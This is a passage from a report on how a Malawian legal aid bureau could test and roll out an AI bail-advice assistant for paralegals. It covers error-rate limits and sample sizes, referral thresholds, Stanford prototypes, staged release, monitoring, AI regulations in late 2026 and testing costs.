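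| Critical errors found | Limit of 3% | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.5% | Limit of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 160 | 470 | 950 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 210 | 630 | 1,260 | 6,300 |

A limit of 0.5% on critical errors is defensible for this tool. If a critical error does 365 times as much harm as a good answer does good, and paralegals catch half of these errors, the tool is no better than no advice once about 0.55% of its answers contain a critical error.

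Before testing starts, the Bureau has to fix the number of questions and the number of errors it will accept. A team that keeps adding questions until the result looks good will eventually pass a bad tool. Small tests also reject good tools. An assistant with a true critical-error rate of 0.1% would have a 45% chance of failing a 600-question test that allows no critical errors. If the Bureau used 1,260 questions and accepted up to two critical errors, the same assistant would pass 87% of the time, and the limit on the critical-error rate would still be 0.5%.

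This assumes the questions are independent. Six hundred questions made by rewording 60 cases ten times each provide much less information than 600 independent questions. If the correlation between errors on versions of the same case is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 600 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 109, independent questions. With no critical errors, the upper limit on the critical error rate would then be about 2.7%.

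The Bureau should also report results by language and type of charge. If it divides 600 questions equally among two languages and three charges, each combination gets 100. The tool could answer all 100 questions on assault in Chichewa correctly and still have a true error rate near 3% on such questions. One compromise is to require an error rate of at most 0.5% overall and 1% in each language, which 300 questions per language can support.

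The overall error rate also needs to reflect real use. Suppose the assistant makes critical errors in 1% of English answers and 5% of Chichewa answers. A test with equal numbers of questions in each language would give an overall rate of 3%, but if four fifths of real questions were in Chichewa, the rate in use would be 4.2%.

### Answering more or erring less

The assistant has to decline every question outside its permitted use, even if the model could answer it well. Ordinary software can do much of this screening. The paralegal enters the suspect's age and charge, and the program refers a 14-year-old's case to a lawyer before it reaches the language model. The program won't catch every such question, because a question about bail may also mention a paper the police want the suspect to sign. The Bureau needs a separate test set of questions that the assistant should decline, including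 many that look like ordinary bail questions. If the assistant declines all 300 questions in such a set, the Bureau can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than 1% of questions like them.

The assistant should also decline a permitted question when it is likely to be wrong. It needs some sign of this, such as passages that match the question poorly, or different answers when the software asks the model the same thing five times. The developer sets a threshold, and the assistant refers the less certain questions to a lawyer. Raising the threshold reduces errors but leaves more people waiting for an answer. Here is how that might look with 600 permitted questions:

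| Share referred | Questions answered | Critical errors | Rate among answers | True rate could be as high as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 540 | 7 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 420 | 1 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 240 | 0 | 0% | 1.2% |

The most cautious setting makes no critical errors, but it answers so few questions that its results support a slightly weaker claim than the results at 30% referral. A cautious assistant therefore needs a longer test. The Bureau would have to ask about 860 questions to get 600 answers from an assistant that refers 30% of them. The Bureau would also need new questions, because a threshold chosen to suit one set will look better on that set than it really is.

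If paralegals ask 200 permitted questions a week and the assistant answers all of them, it makes about six critical errors a week. If it refers 30% of them to lawyers, it makes about one critical error every three weeks, but lawyers receive 60 referrals a week, which take ten hours at ten minutes each. If nobody has those ten hours, the suspects wait in their cells, so the Bureau should count a referral that no lawyer answers as a failure of the tool. A good referral also gives the paralegal something to act on, such as a telephone number and the time by which the police must bring the suspect to court.

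### Five prototypes at Stanford

Meeting standards like these takes longer than building the tool. From January to June 2026, five student teams in Hagan and Al Haider's class at Stanford University worked with three American legal aid organisations. Besides the housing hotline, they built tools to write letters for tenants with disabilities, find defects in eviction notices and help tenants reopen cases they had lost by missing a deadline. The fifth tool works out which charges on an Oklahoma criminal record a person can have cleared. It is the closest of the five to criminal defence, but it only helps after the case is over. None of the five was ready for wide release that summer.

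All the teams had something working within weeks, and testing took up most of the remaining time. They judged each tool on five points, which Hagan and Al Haider call gates:

1. It gives accurate answers, with a known error rate.
2. The people it is for can use it, whatever their language or literacy.
3. A person controls every decision that could harm someone.
4. The organisation can staff it and fit it into its work.
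5. It stays accurate and affordable after the builders leave.

Hagan and Al Haider think a tool should meet the first three before it handles real cases and the other two before it becomes part of regular work. The order matters. One team that tested accuracy and usability at the same time found an error in its legal rules and lost about two weeks repeating tests.

Testing single questions would have missed some of the failures. In the letter-writing tool, a long conversation could exceed the amount of text the model can process at once, so a tenant might ask early on to keep an emotional support animal and get a letter that read well but didn't mention it. The team changed the tool to store each important fact separately as the tenant gave it and to write the letter from that record. A bail assistant could lose the suspect's age in the same way, so the test should include long conversations.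 The hotline's Spanish version failed only when the legal aid office's own paralegals tried it. In Malawi, that would be a reason to have paralegals test the Chichewa version in the first weeks.

Two teams kept language models out of the central legal reasoning. The Oklahoma tool follows a decision tree based on the statutes and uses AI for one narrow classification step. Fixed rules were much less successful on eviction notices, where a program that matched text patterns never exceeded about 20% accuracy. For bail, rules could calculate time limits, and a language model could explain them and help draft the application.

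The students' results suggest that a project should set aside much more time for testing than for the first prototype. They don't show that a professional developer would fail, because the students had only six months and little experience of the law involved.

### Testing the tool with its users

The eviction team argued that a tool with 70% accuracy and mandatory review by a lawyer is safer than one with 95% accuracy and no review. The weaker tool gets 30 answers in 100 wrong and the stronger one gets 5 wrong, so this is true only if the lawyers catch more than five sixths of the weaker tool's errors. Busy lawyers may not manage that. But the team is right that accuracy alone can't settle whether a tool is safe, because the defendant relies on the advice he gets after a paralegal has read the tool's answer.

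The Bureau could measure this with closed cases, so that mistakes would hurt nobody. It would give 60 paralegals 15 cases each. Half the paralegals, chosen at random, would use the assistant, and the others would use their normal handbook. Lawyers would then mark the final advice without knowing who had used which. About 430 pieces of advice per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong advice from 10% to 5%. This trial would produce 450 per group, which leaves little margin because answers from the same paralegal tend to resemble each other, and that raises the number needed.

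The trial should also include some answers that the Bureau knows are wrong. If the paralegals catch 50 out of 100 of these answers, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. The Bureau should tell them beforehand that the assistant makes mistakes, but not which answers are wrong.

People behave differently in a quiet test room than they do under pressure. The Stanford testers, who played tenants in a classroom, understood the tools but still seemed ready to trust the output without checking it, and frightened people are unlikely to be more careful. A time limit for each case would at least reproduce some of the pressure on a paralegal with twenty prisoners to see. The tests should also include new paralegals, because lawyers from other fields got stuck on the Oklahoma tool while specialists used it easily.

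The team that worked on missed deadlines changed its plans for this reason. It had intended the tool for tenants who were days from losing their homes, but concluded that those tenants couldn't check a sworn court document, so it gave the tool to legal aid staff instead. The team also decided that "better than nothing" is the right standard for measuring a tool's impact but the wrong one for releasing it. Applied strictly, that position would hold back tools that do more good than harm. It is more persuasive when there is an option between full release and none. Supervised use is often such an option, because it lets some people benefit while the office learns how the tool fails.

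### From a silent trial to staged release

In a silent trial, the assistant answers real questions as they come in, but nobody acts on its answers. The paralegals advise suspects as they always have, and lawyers later mark both sets of advice. This shows whether real questions are harder than the test questions. It also shows how often the paralegals are wrong, which the Bureau probably doesn't know.

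Collecting 600 questions would take 12 weeks at 50 a week. A lawyer should review disagreements within a day, because sometimes the assistant will be right and a suspect will be about to miss a deadline. Since these are live cases, the trial needs the suspects' consent and a confidential service. This trial can't show how paralegals would use the answers, so the trial with closed cases is still necessary.

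After that, the Bureau can release the tool in stages. WakiliBot, a chatbot in Uganda, is a good model for this, although it handles complaints about digital finance, such as fraud and unauthorised fees. According to IPA, the pilot starts with 100 to 150 users, expands to between 1,000 and 1,500, and reaches up to 10,000 only if the tool meets its performance benchmarks. The researchers compare its answers with standards that lawyers have written. Results are due in 2027, so the pilot has not yet shown that this plan works.

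A small first stage is useful for finding common problems, such as a menu that nobody understands. It is poor at finding rare ones. If 150 people ask one question each and 0.5% of the answers contain a critical error, there is a 47% chance that no critical error will occur. For a dispute over a fee, that may be acceptable. A bail assistant needs the large test first, and the Bureau could then release it like this:

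| Stage | Paralegals | Review by lawyers | Condition for moving on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | Every answer, before anyone acts on it | 300 answers with no critical error |
| 2 | 40 | One answer in five, within a day | 600 reviewed answers with no critical error |
| 3 | All trained paralegals | A random sample every month | Continued use depends on the results |

If a critical error reaches a defendant at any stage, the Bureau should stop using the tool for that type of question until it understands the cause. It should also name the person who can order the stop. One Stanford team worked for two quarters before it learned that its main contact had no authority to approve a pilot. The same confusion about authority would be worse if someone had to switch the tool off.

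### Incidents and retesting

Many errors will not lead to complaints. With the Oklahoma tool, a client may learn only months later that a court has rejected a petition, by which time it is hard to connect the rejection with anything the tool did. A suspect whose application left out a good ground for bail would simply go back to prison. The Bureau should therefore follow up a random sample of cases after two or three weeks and compare the magistrate's decision with the advice.

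Paralegals also need an easy way to report a bad answer without being blamed for believing it. Each report should record the question, the retrieved passages, the answer, the version of the model and library, and what happened to the suspect. These records would be useful to a prosecutor, so the Bureau should leave out names and the suspect's account wherever it can, and delete what it no longer needs.

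A tool that passed in January may fail in June. The Bureau should repeat the test in three situations:

- The law changes. Lawyers first correct the reference answers, because the old ones would now reward mistakes.
- Someone adds documents to the library or changes the search. A new batch of robbery rulings can push the right passage on theft out of the top results.
- The developer changes the model or its instructions. The contract should require notice, since an outside provider can otherwise replace the model without the Bureau knowing.

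In the Stanford teams' Oklahoma tool, legal staff can edit a waiting period in plain language, and saving the change reruns the test cases automatically. Rerunning old questions takes little work and shows whether a change has broken something. But to support a new claim that critical errors are below 0.5%, the Bureau needs questions it has never used, because developers will have corrected the tool on the old ones.

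### What the rules require in December 2026

No major set of rules on AI in law would require the Bureau to do any of this, and most don't cover a tool for the defence.

The European Union's AI Act puts the strictest duties on systems it calls high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act doesn't define with a number. Annex III lists these systems, including those that help a court, or someone acting for it, research and interpret facts and law, but it doesn't mention defence lawyers. In an EU country, Ghana's Eskwai Clerk would probably be high-risk because judges use it, while the same company's platform for legal aid staff probably would not.

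These duties also start later than planned. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), and the new date for the systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026).

General chatbots are a harder case. The European Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as presuming that a widely marketed, multi-purpose system has high-risk uses unless its provider clearly excludes them in all its documents, so a sentence in the terms of service might not be enough. If the final version keeps this approach, a chatbot that its provider advertises for legal research could come under the strict rules, even though a specialised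 tool for defenders does not.

Another EU duty does cover defence tools. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it, with some exceptions. Lewis Silkin gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems on the market before August 2026, and that date has passed. The marking may help a court identify an AI-written brief, but it doesn't make the brief more accurate.

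In December 2025, UNESCO published guidelines on AI in courts. They set out fifteen principles, according to Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025). CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes the guidelines as guidance for judicial institutions and individual judges. They aren't binding, and they aren't addressed to legal aid offices.

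A California law signed on 30 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), regulates lawyers rather than the tool. Lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI. They must take reasonable steps to verify its output, and they must tell the court when they have used it for a document they submit. They also may not enter confidential or identifying details into a system that people outside their control can read. Identifying details include parties' addresses, so a defender couldn't type a client's fixed address into an ordinary public chatbot to draft a bail application. These duties apply to both public defenders and prosecutors, and such laws normally take effect on 1 January.

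Limits on unlicensed legal practice matter most for tools that defendants use themselves. In the United States, each state decides what counts as practising law, and most treat unlicensed practice as both a crime and a civil offence. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) has warned that it is unclear whether legal AI tools for the public break these rules, and courts may soon have to decide. Berman's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* describes a March 2026 lawsuit in which the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT practises law without a licence.

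States are taking different approaches. In September 2025 Colorado became the first to adopt a general policy of not prosecuting certain tools. Bednarz and colleagues support such policies but acknowledge that they don't change the law, prevent private lawsuits or bind the next regulator. New York's Senate, by contrast, has advanced a bill that would let people sue the operator of a chatbot that gives advice only a licensed professional may give, according to Holland & Knight's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*.

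| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Tool for defence lawyers | Tool for defendants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU high-risk duties | Start in December 2027 | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| EU marking of AI text | In force | Covered | Covered |
| UNESCO guidelines | Voluntary, for courts | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's SB 574 | Signed, normally in force from January | Covered through the lawyer's duties | Not covered |
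| US limits on unlicensed practice | In force, different in each state | Rarely a problem | Often unclear |

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate, and none would apply to a paralegal tool in Malawi unless its provider also sold it in Europe. The tool would still have to follow Malawi's own rules about who may practise law. When a developer says that a tool complies with the regulations, the Bureau therefore learns very little about whether the tool's answers on bail are right.

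### Can a poor office afford this?

If a lawyer needs 30 minutes to write the checklist for a question and ten minutes to mark the answer, testing 600 questions would take roughly 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's work. That is about 0.4% of the time the Bureau's 48 lawyers work in a year. The trials with paralegals would take more time, and clients would wait longer in the meantime, so an office with 520 cases per lawyer has good reason to object that it can't spare anyone. But an assistant that made six critical errors a week would make about 300 in a year, and lawyers would have to deal with the consequences of many of them.

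Using a language model to grade the answers could save much of the marking time, but the results would be less certain. If the grader detects only 80% of critical errors and finds none in 600 answers, the upper limit on the critical error rate is 0.5% / 0.8, or about 0.6%, instead of 0.5%. The Bureau can make this correction only if its lawyers have measured what share of critical errors the grader misses.

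Sharing test materials would save more. Hagan and Al Haider's laboratory is setting up the Legal Help Commons, where projects can publish their standards, test cases and records of failures for others to use. Its first packages come from the five prototypes, so a Malawian office could reuse the methods but hardly any of the law. African countries with similar bail procedures could also pool the messages that paralegals collect, with each country's lawyers writing their own answers. They should keep some of the messages private, because a developer who has seen the questions can train a tool to pass the test.

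Few cost figures have been published. The Stanford team that built the letter-writing tool admitted that it had not worked out what the tool would cost to run, and Hagan and Al Haider point out that students build on free services and so don't see what their tools would cost. Their scarcest resource was often the time of the lawyers who had to review test cases. IPA reports that an earlier programme in Uganda, in which caseworkers helped people with complaints, improved the results but was too expensive to expand. The WakiliBot researchers are collecting cost data to compare the chatbot with human legal aid, which should produce some of the first useful figures.

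A company that offers its tool for free could pay independent lawyers to test it, and a donor that funds the software could include the test in the same grant. If nobody will pay for a test, the Bureau can choose a use with lower stakes. For a tool that only lists what to bring to a bail hearing, an error limit of 3% may be good enough, and testing for that takes 100 questions. The Bureau could also adopt a search tool that opens the original document and leaves the answer to the lawyer. The most common bail questions may not need a language model, because a lawyer could answer them once, in English and Chichewa, on a printed sheet for every police station.
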